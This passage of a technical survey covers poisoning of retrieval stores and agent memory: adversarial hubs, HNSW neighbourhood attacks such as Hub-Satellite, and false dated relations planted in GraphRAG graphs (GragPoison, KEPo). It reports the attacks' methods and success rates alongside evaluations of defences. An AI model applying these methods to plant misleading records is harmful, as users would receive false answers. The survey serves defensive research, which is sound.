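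All three scenarios require the attacker to insert vectors directly. The attacker chooses a vector's position and can then attach any text to it. An ordinary user of an agent can't do this, because the memory software computes the embedding from the text it stores. Such a user would need a text whose embedding is near a centre. Pathak and Sharma produced such texts by automated search. The texts' embeddings had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended position, but the texts were strings of unrelated words. A system like Mem0, which extracts facts from messages and rewrites them, would probably store something quite different.

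A vector that does not match its text is also easy to remove. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding the collection with a new model eliminates the hostile vectors, but they consider this impractical for large databases. An agent's memory is much smaller, and at the 26 milliseconds per text that Pathak and Sharma measured, re-embedding 1,000 records would take under half a minute. The same model should work too, since it would compute the new vectors from the texts.

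### Scanning for hubs after insertion

One possible control transforms all embeddings so that hubs lose their advantage. Li and colleagues tried three transformations. The best subtracts the average vector before comparing directions. It cut the hostile share to 2–12% but also lost 23–41% of the correct results. Another kept most correct results but left the hostile share at 65–83%. Zhang and colleagues had already found that such methods fail against hubs aimed at a single concept.

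Scanning leaves the embeddings alone and looks for records with unusual counts. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner from the network company Cisco. It runs a mixed set of test queries made from cluster centres, random stored items and, where available, real user queries. It then combines several signals for each record:

- the z-score of its count, with more weight for high ranks and close matches;
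- the spread of its appearances over clusters of queries, on a scale from 0 (all in one cluster) to 1 (evenly over all of them);
- whether it keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries.

The spread score helps separate a hub from a record that is only popular within its own subject. On test sets of images and financial text, the scanner found 90% of planted hubs when it could flag 0.2% of all records, and 100% when it could flag 0.4%. In a store of a million records, flagging 0.2% leaves 2,000 for someone to review. The default "high risk" label goes to the top 1% of scores, so even a clean store will produce alerts.

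Results depend heavily on the test queries. Li and colleagues built a simpler scanner that draws its test queries from the stored documents and removes any record with more than twice the median count. The scanner cut the hostile share on HotpotQA from 77% to 7% against the attacker with exported vectors. It cut the share only from 93% to 92% against vectors built from substitute questions, because document-like queries rarely reach the region where questions fall. Real user queries should work better, though Li and colleagues did not test them.

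A scan also comes after the fact, so a hub can do harm until the next one runs.

### Admission control by hubness

Pathak and Sharma apply the same idea before a record enters the index. The system keeps a fixed set of $M$ reference queries, called sentinels. For each sentinel $q_j$ it stores $\tau_j$, the similarity of the k-th best record, which a newcomer must beat to enter that query's top k. The hub score of a new record $d$ is the share of sentinels whose results it would enter:

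$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,d \cdot q_j > \tau_j\,]$$

The gate holds back any record whose score reaches a threshold, which Pathak and Sharma set so that about 1% of ordinary documents would fail. With 5,571 sentinels and k=10, the threshold was 0.0007, so a record fails if it would enter the results of about four sentinels. At this setting, the gate caught all the planted hubs in the main test and an average of 91% of those written as actual text. Scoring a record and updating the thresholds took about 3% of the time needed to store a document.

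The two teams disagree on whether to run a separate check for each topic. Habler and colleagues report that scanning by topic found every targeted hub that a general scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma tested five embedding models and found no benefit from topic checks. They attribute this to embeddings occupying a narrow cone, so a record that scores unusually high across one topic also scores fairly high on others. They accept that topic checks may help when a store contains an isolated subject, which would reconcile the results.

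The gate also held back 86% of natural hubs, which is a more serious problem because documents that many queries retrieve are often the useful ones. In *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, Pathak (2026) measured how much a gate of this type reduces retrieval quality, using samples of 3,000 documents about Covid-19. Checking new documents reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by 27%, and removing already admitted documents that later failed the check reduced it by 45%. Nearly 97% of the documents were still in the store at the end, but the gate had blocked 64% of the appearances that relevant documents would have made.

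The gate also reacts slowly when users move to a new subject. If the gate needs 14 sentinels against a hub to remove it and the new subject has none, the system must collect them from queries as they arrive. In Pathak's model, a hub that keeps appearing reaches users at least 14 times before the gate removes it.

### Coordinated records that each pass the check

A gate that looks for hubs misses records that serve only one question, and an attacker can plant several of those. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) attack their own gate by surrounding a target question with ten records that few sentinels would retrieve. On a collection of 100,000 documents, the ten records took an average of 9.9 of the top ten places in a live HNSW index. When the false claim was written in ordinary, fluent text, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated it for 88% of the targets, compared with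 0% without the attack.

One defence is to compare records that arrive together. A check for groups of near-identical records caught the basic attack every time. If the attacker spread the records out a little, however, they kept an average of 4.5 of the ten places, even with a second check for records that serve the same sentinels. Stricter thresholds helped only once the checks rejected nearly every legitimate batch on a single topic. The number of places kept depends on calibration, since a separate test with the same embedding model left the attacker with 8.8.

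Pathak and Sharma argue that no check of this type can do much better. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the distribution of attack batches and $\mathcal{B}$ the distribution of legitimate batches on one topic. For any such check $D$,

$$\text{recall}(D) - \text{FPR}(D) \le \text{TV}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B})$$

Recall is the share of attack batches that the check flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate batches it flags. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If TV were 0.03, a check that flags 1% of legitimate batches could flag at most 4% of attack batches.

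The result rests on these assumptions:

- The check sees only the embeddings of the records that arrive together and the sentinel queries. It does not see later user queries or where the records came from.
- Attack batches and legitimate batches contain the same number of records.
- The decision depends only on that input, possibly with some randomness.

The inequality is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, and it limits a defender only if the distance between them is small. The evidence that it is small comes from an experiment in which Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on every signal they could compute at admission. The classifier could not distinguish attacks from legitimate batches placed in the same region of the embedding space, and it caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. This failure does not prove that no better classifier exists. The legitimate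 batches were also partly artificial, since the experiment moved real topic batches to the places where an attack would sit. The same classifier separated attacks perfectly from real niche topics in their natural positions, so a store that rarely receives new material in thinly covered areas might do better than the 4.2% suggests.

The proof of this limit covers only filters that use embeddings and sentinels, though the abstract extends the limit to every filter applied when documents arrive. The proof does not cover checking the text for false claims or checking a record's origin. Pathak and Sharma also tested one filter that reads text, which looks for unnatural wording, and it caught none of the fluent records.

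### What checks at retrieval time recover

User queries can help distinguish planted records from a legitimate new batch of documents in a way that embeddings alone cannot. Many people interested in the subject ask questions that retrieve the legitimate documents, while the planted records are retrieved almost only for their target. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that flags a query if most of its results are recent and few other queries retrieve the same group. It caught all 300 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. They expect it to weaken if the attacker picks a popular question, adds the records slowly, or sends fake queries to simulate demand.

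Other work from 2026 looks for coordination among the retrieved records. Planted records that support the same claim tend to resemble each other, and *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that they were closer to one another than to genuine documents in 896 of 900 cases. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, use this resemblance in CoordGuard, which measures how similar the retrieved passages are to each other and to the query, links the pairs that stand out, and removes the strongest group. In tests with up to three hostile passages among five, CoordGuard reduced attack success from 58% to 17% on queries for which a hostile passage had been retrieved. Accuracy without an attack fell from 33% to 19%, because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 32% but left attack success at 33%.

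CoordGuard might do worse against the attack on Pathak and Sharma's gate, because it looks for pairs that are more similar than the median pair, and hostile results may not stand out when they make up all ten. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) warns that in a widely used benchmark, the five passages planted for each target closely resemble each other, so filters that look for redundancy partly detect how the benchmark was made. An attacker who varied the passages more would be harder to catch.

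Xu, Zhou and colleagues make new records searchable at once but hide any that a check has not approved by a deadline. When checks ran late, this cut the number of times a poisoned record was returned from 34 to 7, but genuine records also disappeared for about five seconds until their checks finished. The deadline does not stop a hostile record that passes the check, and the detector they tried caught 125 of 128 attacks of the type it was built for but only 4 of 64 of another type.

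Counting appearances also misses some attacks on an index. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes the Hub-Satellite attack, and k-occurrence counts detected none of its records. The attack's "hubs" are not hubs in the sense used here.

### From document collections to agent memory

All the measurements in this section come from collections of documents, images or audio rather than agent memory. Cisco's scanner announcement is titled *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*, but it covers company documents and customer support systems. The closest result on agent memory is the one from *Hidden in Memory* on queries far from the attacker's goal, but its poisoned records were not built as hubs.

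Some of the findings probably apply to agent memory in a different form. Li and colleagues found that a single overall centre attracts more queries in a small store than in a large one. An agent's memory may hold only a few hundred records, so an attacker who could insert vectors might need just one or two. False alarms may also do more harm. A note on the user's job or diet is relevant to many requests, so it could look like a hub, and a gate might then block one of the most useful records in the store.

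The demand signal is probably weaker in a memory that serves one person. Many genuine memories answer only one or two questions, so a planted record with a single target would not look unusual. Shared memories have more queries to compare and more information about who wrote what. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, proposes a defence for agent memory that looks for coordinated entries in each batch's metadata. An attacker with several accounts may find the metadata harder to disguise than the text. The limit that Pathak and Sharma proved does not apply to this defence, because it uses more than embeddings.

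## Poisoning the search graph inside a vector index

A hub reaches the prompt because it scores well against many queries. But a vector index scores only the records its search reaches, so an attacker has to get a record onto the search path as well as close to the query.

### How HNSW builds and searches its graph

Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced HNSW in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*. Every record is a node in a ground layer, with links to some of the records near it. The layers above hold smaller and smaller random samples of the records, so their links span longer distances. When the index adds a record, it draws the record's highest layer at random:

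$$\ell = \left\lfloor \frac{-\ln u}{\ln M} \right\rfloor$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $M$ is the number of links a new record receives in each layer, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $M=16$, one record in 16 appears above the ground layer, and one in 256 appears at least two layers up. A store of two million records has about 125,000 in the first upper layer and about 30 in the fourth.

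The index adds a record in four steps:

1. It starts from a fixed entry point in the top layer and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the new record. When no neighbour is closer, it drops down a layer and continues from the same place.
2. From the new record's own highest layer downwards, it searches more widely and collects a list of nearby candidates.
3. It links the new record to the nearest candidate. It accepts each further candidate only if that candidate is closer to the new record than to every neighbour already chosen.
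4. It adds the links in both directions. If an old record now has too many, the index chooses again among that record's links and drops some.

The rule in step 3 prevents all of a record's links from going to near-duplicates. Malkov and Yashunin found that without this rule, searches in clustered data got stuck at the edge of a cluster.

A query follows the same greedy descent to the ground layer. There, the search keeps a list of the best records found so far, up to a length set by the search width (*ef*). It repeatedly takes the best record whose neighbours it has not yet examined and scores those neighbours. It stops when the list is full and the best remaining record scores worse than everything on it. A greater width makes the search slower but finds more of the true nearest records. $M$ controls how well connected the graph is, with sensible values from about 5 to 48.

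### A record the search never visits

The four Northgate records can serve as a toy graph. For the query about paying the invoice, A (bank details) scored 0.82, B (the approval rule) 0.74, C (the delivery day) 0.51 and D (the outside address) 0.12. Suppose the links form a chain, A–C–D–B, and the search starts at C. A real index would link four records more densely, but the chain shows what can happen in one part of a large graph.

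With k=2 and a width of 2, the search scores C's neighbours, A and D. It keeps A and C and drops D, which ranks last of the three. A has no other neighbours, so the search stops and returns A and C. It never computes B's score, because the only path to B runs through D. With a width of 3, the search keeps D, examines its neighbours and finds B.

Suppose D loses its link to B, while B keeps its link to D. The search can only follow links out of records it has already reached, so it cannot find B at any width. Step 4 can produce such one-way links, because the index trims the old record's list without removing the link that points back. In principle, an attacker could hide a genuine record by adding new ones around its neighbours. That would take some luck, since the attacker cannot see the graph and would have to make the index drop every link to the record.

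Records can also become unreachable by accident. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found that this happens very rarely while an index is being built, but does happen when the index puts a new record in a deleted record's place. They repeatedly deleted a random 5% of a collection of image vectors and reinserted it. After about 3,000 rounds, 3–4% of the records had no incoming links, and searches could not find them even with a greater search width. This is equivalent to replacing the whole collection 150 times, which is more turnover than most agent memories will ever have.

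Xiao and colleagues also describe a simple check that involves searching the index for every record it holds and noting which ones the search does not return. They put the missing records in a second, smaller index and search both.

The search can perform badly on some arrangements of records even when no links are missing. In *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, Indyk and Xu (2023) constructed sets of points in a plane on which the search time of HNSW grew in proportion to the size of the set. In DiskANN, a similar index, the search could examine a tenth of all points before it found any of the five nearest to the query. However, Indyk and Xu chose the position of every point, which someone who adds a few texts to a store cannot do.

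### Why attacks weaken in large stores

HNSW can miss an attacker's records just as it misses genuine ones. A preliminary study in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* uses two earlier attacks on document collections to measure how much this hinders the attacker.

The first is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an attack designed for questions the attacker knows in advance. Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text is similar enough to the question to be among the top results, and the generation condition is that a model reading it gives the attacker's answer. A separate part of the text meets each condition. With five planted texts per question in a collection of 2.68 million, the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions, although the attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model.

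The second attack covers a topic instead of a single question. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edit existing documents to match more questions from a list on a controversial topic and to favour one side. They then add a short string, optimised on a public ranking model, that makes the documents rank as more relevant. In a user test, people's opinions shifted by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system.

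The preliminary study planted 40 or 60 documents per topic in collections of Wikipedia articles. It then tested retrieval with 5,000 questions on the same topic, none of which the attacker had seen. With HNSW, PoisonedRAG's retrieval success on these questions was 90.8% in a collection of 10,000 documents and 9.6% in one of 100,000. Topic-FlipRAG's success rate fell from 93.7% at 10,000 documents to 9.2% at 500,000.

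Most of this drop occurs because a larger collection holds more genuine documents on the topic, and these outrank the poisoned ones. The test also put PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage, because its 40 or 60 documents targeted only ten or fifteen questions. It still had 100% retrieval success on those questions.

To isolate the effect of the index, the study ran Topic-FlipRAG with exact search and with HNSW on the questions used to build the attack. Retrieval success was 8.6 percentage points lower with HNSW at 500,000 documents and 17.4 points lower at one million. The trend was the same for unseen questions. The study gives no comparable figure for genuine documents, so it is unclear whether HNSW misses planted documents more often than genuine ones.

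Two other attacks worked almost as well with an index as without one: the Black-Hole attack by Li and colleagues, and the ten records that Pathak and Sharma placed around a single known question. The difference is probably in how closely the planted records match the query. Pathak and Sharma's records had a similarity of about 0.98 to the target question, when about 0.68 was enough for a place in the top ten. A search that moves towards the query will almost certainly find records that close. Topic-FlipRAG's documents have to serve many questions at once, so they match each one less closely and the search is more likely to miss them.

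### The Hub-Satellite attack

The main attack in *Poisoning the Neighborhood* is designed for this harder case, where the HNSW store is large and the attacker has never seen the questions. The attacker knows that the system uses HNSW but doesn't know the HNSW settings, the embedding model or the store's contents, and can only publish documents that the system may later collect.

Most of the planted documents are Satellites, each written for a different group of likely questions on the topic, so that at least one should match whatever a user asks. A few others are connecting documents, which the paper calls Hubs, although they are not hubs in the usual sense. They cover what all the groups have in common, so their embeddings lie near those of many Satellites, and HNSW is likely to link them to those Satellites. A search that reaches one planted document then examines its neighbours and finds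 more planted documents.

HNSW's rule for choosing links probably helps. If it links a genuine record to one planted document, it tends not to link that record to other planted documents close to the first. The search then reaches those others through the first one.

All the documents promote the same product or practice with the same claim, for example that payday loans help people manage debt. The attack succeeds if the model's answer repeats the claim or recommends the product for the promised benefit. Keyword rules determined whether an attack had succeeded, and they agreed with GPT-4o's judgement in 93% of cases. The table shows averages over eight topics, with 60 planted documents, five retrieved documents and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) as the model.

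| Documents in store | Retrieval success, PoisonedRAG | Retrieval success, Topic-FlipRAG | Retrieval success, Hub-Satellite | Attack success, Hub-Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5.4% | 12.2% | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 8.9% | 79.4% | 34.4% |
| 2 million | 0.6% | 6.0% | 74.0% | 31.29% |

With 40 planted documents in a store of two million, retrieval success was still over 72%, and attack success was 29.5%. Sixty documents are 0.003% of a store that size. Without any retrieved documents, the model mentioned the promoted products in fewer than 1% of its answers.

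Both the test questions and the questions used to build the attack came from a language model, which may have made the task easier. On real questions from public datasets, retrieval success at two million fell to 59–61% and attack success to 24–26%, with an average of only 77 questions per topic. The attack also worked when the system used a different embedding model from the one the attacker had prepared it with, with retrieval success of 60–69%.

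Competition from genuine documents mattered here too. In specialised collections of two million documents, the 40-document attack had a retrieval success of 48% on medical abstracts from PubMed and 93% on texts from a US environmental database. PubMed probably has far more genuine material on the health topics than the environmental database has on mould and household pests.

### What the links contribute

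The paper also examined whether the intended neighbourhood forms inside the index. It does in the sense that all the planted documents were connected to each other in the two-million-document graph. About 45% of the Satellites had a direct link to a connecting document. The rest must have been joined through other Satellites, so part of the neighbourhood would probably have formed without the connecting documents, among documents that share a topic and a claim.

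With a search width of 16, a search that had reached one planted document went on to visit an average of 26 of the other 39. With a width of 128, it visited 37. A visited document still has to outscore the genuine ones to appear in the results.

A better test of the design is to replace the connecting documents with Satellites. At a width of 16, the full attack with 40 documents had a retrieval success of 65.9%, compared with 56.3% for Satellites alone. With exact search, which doesn't use links, the difference was only 0.7 points, so about nine points of the gain came from the graph.

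But that is a very narrow search. At a width of 256, the graph accounted for only 0.7 points of the gain with 40 documents and 1.0 with 60. The main results used a width of 128, where overall retrieval success had almost levelled off (73.8% with 60 documents, against 74.1% at 256), so the links probably added little to those results. Most of the attack's success seems to come from covering the topic well, which should work on any kind of index. The title's emphasis on the neighbourhood is therefore somewhat misleading, although the links could matter more in systems that keep the search narrow for speed.

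### The defences tested

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a document appears in results, or how many links lead to it | Flagged none of the planted documents |
| Clustering the five results and removing suspicious ones (RAGDefender) | Removed 21–24% of planted documents when one was present, and 61–63% of the genuine ones beside it |
| Removing text that a language model finds hard to predict | Removing half of the planted documents also removed 26% of the genuine ones |
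| Rewording the user's question | Left average attack success at 34.5% |
| Reordering the top 50 results with a second model | Lowered attack success by 3–5 points |

Counting appearances and incoming links fails because the documents divide a topic among themselves, so none has an unusually high count of either. The thresholds allowed about 1% false alarms. RAGDefender did even worse on clean results, removing 79% of the genuine documents.

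The filter for unpredictable text would have removed about 512,000 genuine documents and left 20 of the 40 planted ones. In a separate test, 20 planted documents chosen at random still had a retrieval success of 60.8%. Rewording queries had little effect because the Satellites already cover many ways of asking. Reordering the results helped slightly, but several planted documents often reached the top 50, and the attack only needed the second model to keep one of them.

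None of these defences checks where the documents came from, or whether dozens of new documents make the same claim about the same product. Checking either might work better. Pathak and Sharma's detector might not, because it looks for recent results that few other queries retrieve, and real users asking about the topic would retrieve the Satellites often.

### Small memories and large shared stores

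An agent's memory of one user is often small enough for exact search. MongoDB's *Improved Multitenancy Support in Vector Search* (2026) recommends exact search when each user has fewer than about 10,000 vectors, and gives an assistant's memory of past conversations as an example. In the preliminary study, exact search took 70.5 milliseconds for 500,000 documents, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for HNSW. Exact search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents, so 10,000 should take under two milliseconds.

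Some databases make this choice automatically. By default, Qdrant builds no HNSW graph for a segment, or part of a collection, until the segment holds 10,000 kilobytes of vectors (Couzon, 2026, *What to Check Before Tuning a Qdrant Collection*). That is about 3,300 records if each embedding has 768 numbers of four bytes. Weaviate offers an index that uses exact search until it holds 10,000 objects and then converts to HNSW. A developer who tests a new, small memory may therefore not be testing the index that the memory will use later.

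Exact search removes the problem of unreachable records and makes the links between planted documents useless, but it does not make a small memory safer against poisoning overall. At 10,000 documents, even PoisonedRAG had a retrieval success rate of over 90% on questions it was not written for, with at most 60 planted documents. The difference between PubMed and the environmental database suggests that the number of genuine records on the same subject is what protects a store. A personal memory may have only two or three records on a given subject, and a few planted ones could outnumber them.

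The results on two million documents apply more directly to large shared stores, such as a company's knowledge base or a memory bank that serves many users. Such stores often use HNSW and collect text from many sources. The results also apply more directly to stores that keep the original wording of documents. Splitting the planted documents into chunks did not weaken the attack, but Mem0's extraction step would discard most of the wording that makes each Satellite match its group of questions.

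A shared index could also let one user affect what another user's agent retrieves, even if neither user can read the other's records. MongoDB notes that HNSW builds one graph over all users' vectors and becomes less accurate when a query filters the results down to a user with few records. The filter keeps other users' text out of the prompt, but their records still affect which links exist in the graph. One user's additions could push out links that lead to another user's records, and the second user's agent might then miss a memory that nobody had changed. This possibility is untested, and giving each user a separate exact index would rule it out.

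## False relations in knowledge graphs built from documents

A link in a knowledge graph is a statement that goes into the prompt, so a false one can mislead the model directly, whereas the links in an HNSW index only guide the search. The two main attacks that use false relations, GragPoison and KEPo, target GraphRAG, a method for answering questions from a document collection. Graph memories extract and merge relations in a similar way to GraphRAG, and researchers have since adapted GragPoison to agent memory.

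### How GraphRAG builds and searches its graph

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, introduced GraphRAG at Microsoft. The name comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved text. GraphRAG processes the documents before anyone asks a question:

1. It splits them into chunks. A model extracts entities and relations from each chunk and writes a short description of each.
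2. It merges duplicates. Microsoft's *Indexing Dataflow* explains that entities with the same name and type become one, as do relations with the same two endpoints. A model then condenses all the descriptions of a merged item into one summary that should keep every distinct piece of information.
3. It groups closely connected entities into communities, with smaller communities inside larger ones.
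4. A model writes a summary of each community, starting with the relations whose entities have the most connections.

Edge and colleagues give the example of a text about NeoChip, a chipmaker that Quantum Systems acquired in 2016 and whose shares have just begun trading. The model should extract the relation that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. The text doesn't include the date when the ownership ended, so the model has to infer the end from the order of events.

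GraphRAG's global search answers broad questions from the community summaries. Its local search finds the entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question, then adds their relations, communities and source text. Local search puts relations between two selected entities first, and then ranks relations higher when their entities have more connections.

### Why a plain false statement works less well

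*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG, the attack that plants a false answer for each known question. The tests used about 300 questions from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge (MuSiQue), geography, medicine and cybersecurity. The attack succeeded on 70–97% of questions with plain retrieval, 58–68% with GraphRAG's local search and 57–63% with LightRAG, a lighter system that also combines a graph with text search. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the figures include questions that the systems would have got wrong without the attack.

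One example question is how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. Answering it correctly takes two steps, finding that Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL injection and then that a certain kind of endpoint protection mitigates DLL injection. The PoisonedRAG attack skips the first step and names a false mitigation for Stuxnet. With plain retrieval, that statement ranks high because it closely resembles the question.

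In GraphRAG, the extraction model may leave out the false claim, or process it alongside genuine text and produce a correct description. If the claim enters the graph, it leads to an entity with few connections, which local search ranks low. PoisonedRAG still succeeded more than half the time, so these obstacles are only partial. One reason may be that Liang and colleagues reserved half of the prompt's context for source text, so a planted passage could still reach the model in its original wording.

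### One relation behind many questions

GragPoison attacks a step that PoisonedRAG skips, in which the model follows a relation in the graph to reach its answer. For example, the questions of how to mitigate Stuxnet and how to detect it both depend on the relation between Stuxnet and DLL injection. If a false relation links Stuxnet to process hollowing instead, the model will look for ways to mitigate and detect the wrong technique. The same false relation also affects any other question that depends on which technique Stuxnet uses.

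The attacker starts with a set $X$ of target questions. Each question $x$ depends on a set of relations $R_x$, and the attacker wants the smallest set $R$ that includes at least one relation from each:

$$R \cap R_x \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Finding the fewest relations that cover all the targeted questions is the set cover problem. GragPoison solves it approximately by repeatedly choosing the relation that covers the most questions not yet covered. The attacker cannot see the graph, so a language model infers the relations from the questions.

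For each chosen relation, GragPoison plants a competing one with the same subject and a different object of the same type. It keeps the rest of the original wording, so the false description stays close to all the questions that depend on the relation. The planted text also includes a claim that the new relation has replaced the old one, with a date and a reason.

Further planted text connects the false object to supporting entities. These connections raise the rank of the object's relations in local search and help its community rank higher. Going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40–60%.

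The table shows results on GraphRAG when GPT-4o wrote the planted text. Tokens are the units in which a model processes text.

| Dataset | Success, PoisonedRAG | Success, GragPoison | Tokens per question, PoisonedRAG | Tokens per question, GragPoison | Questions per false relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 148.3 | 122.3 | 3.4 |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 154.2 | 104.7 | 3.4 |
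| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 164.8 | 133.0 | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.4% | 96.4% | 138.4 | 116.5 | 2.3 |

GragPoison needed 16–32% less text than PoisonedRAG. The paper's claim of 68% less text doesn't match these counts; in the best case here, GragPoison used 68% as much. The reduction is smaller than one might expect from the number of questions per relation, partly because GragPoison plants eight texts for each relation, while PoisonedRAG plants five for each question. When the small open model Llama 3.1 wrote the texts, the reduction was 37–58%, but success on geography fell to 58.7%.

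Success rates were similar on LightRAG (77–95%) and on nano-GraphRAG, a small reimplementation of GraphRAG (80–98%). The rate was still 87.8% on questions that needed three steps. On MuSiQue, it fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% as the collection grew from a quarter of its documents to all of them. Knowing the real graph raised attackers' success by only 2–8 percentage points, so hiding it from them would not help much.

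The datasets probably favour the attack. Liang and colleagues generated questions by following paths through GraphRAG's own graph, and they used MuSiQue because its annotations show which questions share relations. Real users' questions may have less in common, and the attack would then need more text per question.

GragPoison can also target a specific wrong answer by using that answer as a supporting entity. This succeeded 74–95% of the time, but much of the saving in text disappeared because each question needs its own supporting entity. On MuSiQue and geography, GragPoison used more text than PoisonedRAG. The comparison of success rates is less reliable here because the paper gives PoisonedRAG the same four rates as in the earlier test, which could only be right if every wrong answer had been the one the attacker wanted.

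### What Liang and colleagues tried against it

Rewording the question lowered GragPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 points, because a reworded question still depends on the same relation. Letting the model use its own knowledge lowered it by 1–6 points. Generating three answers and comparing their reasoning stopped roughly 10% of attacks in geography and medicine but did not work in cybersecurity.

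A filter that flags unpredictable text did no better than chance on text written by GPT-4o. On text written by Llama, the filter wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine passages when it caught 80% of the planted ones.

Labelling sources worked much better. Liang and colleagues gave every passage a trust score, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones, and the attack success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the test assumed that the system already knew which sources were questionable.

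### A false fact as the latest update

The false dates were the most important part of GragPoison's wording. Removing them lowered success by an average of 18.3 points, and by 32.9 points on cybersecurity. KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison), an attack by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), centres on a false history. It starts from the system's correct answer and plants a short account that begins with an invented earlier state of knowledge, moves on to the correct answer, and ends with a false one, which it presents as a recent development from an authoritative source.

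Presenting a false claim as the latest entry in a dated history fits the way GraphRAG combines descriptions. If two claims simply contradict each other, the summarising model may choose the correct one. In a dated history, however, both can be true at different times, so a model instructed to keep all distinct information will include both the old fact and the supposed change in a faithful summary. A later question about the present state then calls for the most recent entry, which is the false one. The model would be right to treat NeoChip's change of ownership this way, and nothing in the text itself distinguishes a real change from an invented one.

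GraphRAG can extract separate claims with start and end dates, but Microsoft leaves this step off by default because it usually needs tuning, so dates normally appear only as text in a description. Explicit dates would not be enough to stop the attack, because a system that gives priority to newer facts, as Graphiti does, could accept a false date.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect through conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text $Y$ is to a model that has already read $X$:

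$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text, and $|Y|$ is the text's length in tokens. They argue that a false claim is less surprising after an account of how it came about, and therefore fits better into the existing graph. Their derivation assumes that the account is more probable than the bare claim, and that the claim is almost certain given the account.

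Part of the reduction in perplexity comes only from the text being longer. Suppose a ten-token false claim has a probability of $10^{-20}$, which gives a perplexity of 100. If a ten-token account with the same probability comes first and makes the claim certain, the whole text still has a probability of $10^{-20}$, but its perplexity is 10 because the surprise is averaged over twice as many tokens. GraphRAG also does not use perplexity to merge or rank anything, so the experiments are better evidence than the derivation.

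### KEPo compared with GragPoison

Chen and colleagues used MuSiQue and two sets of longer questions, one about little-known fiction and one about cancer guidelines. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the answer supported the attacker's chosen claim. The table gives averages over the three datasets. CorruptRAG is a later attack in the style of PoisonedRAG, and HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system.

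| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Plain retrieval | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

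KEPo was clearly more successful than the other three attacks on every graph system, while all four were about equally successful with plain retrieval. Global search was harder to attack because a few planted sentences have little influence on the summary of a large community.

KEPo's lead over GragPoison comes mostly from the two new datasets. On the cancer guidelines, with GraphRAG's local search, KEPo reached 63.2% and GragPoison 28.7%. On MuSiQue, KEPo reached 83.2% and GragPoison 80.2% with the same search. With LightRAG's local search, GragPoison was slightly ahead on MuSiQue (76.3% against 75.1%).

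The setup may also have put GragPoison at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues reimplemented GragPoison from its paper and allowed one planted text per question, whereas the original spreads eight texts per relation over different chunks. They also used nano-GraphRAG instead of the full system to save money. Some of the attacks' successes were on questions the system already answered wrongly. On questions it had answered correctly, the average success rates against GraphRAG's local search were 63.1% for KEPo and 48.6% for GragPoison.

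Removing parts of the history gives more direct evidence that it matters. On the fiction questions with LightRAG's local search, the success rate fell from 63.3% to about 46% when either half of the history was removed, and to 36.6% when both were. The success rate improved little once the text was longer than about 100 words.

The planted text rarely came first in the results. On the cancer questions, it was LightRAG's top result about 5% of the time, but it was among the top ten for 69% of questions in local search and 78% in global search. A false update doesn't need to outrank the true fact, because both can appear in the results and the update presents the true fact as outdated.

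An extended version of KEPo invents relations between planted texts with similar target answers so that they form one larger community. The added relations gained only about one to two points on average, so most of the effect comes from the individual histories.

Chen and colleagues tested three defences: rewording questions, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious commands. None lowered attack success by more than 0.6 points. The last two target instructions, and KEPo's text contains none. Chen and colleagues did not test source labels, the control that had worked best against GragPoison.

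### What the attacker needs

Both attacks assume the attacker can place documents in the collection from which the system builds its graph. Liang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the target questions but cannot see the other documents or any part of the system. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can publish on sites the system collects from, such as Wikipedia, and can also ask the system questions to learn its original answers. GraphRAG rebuilds its graph when the collection changes, so a planted document has no effect until the next rebuild.

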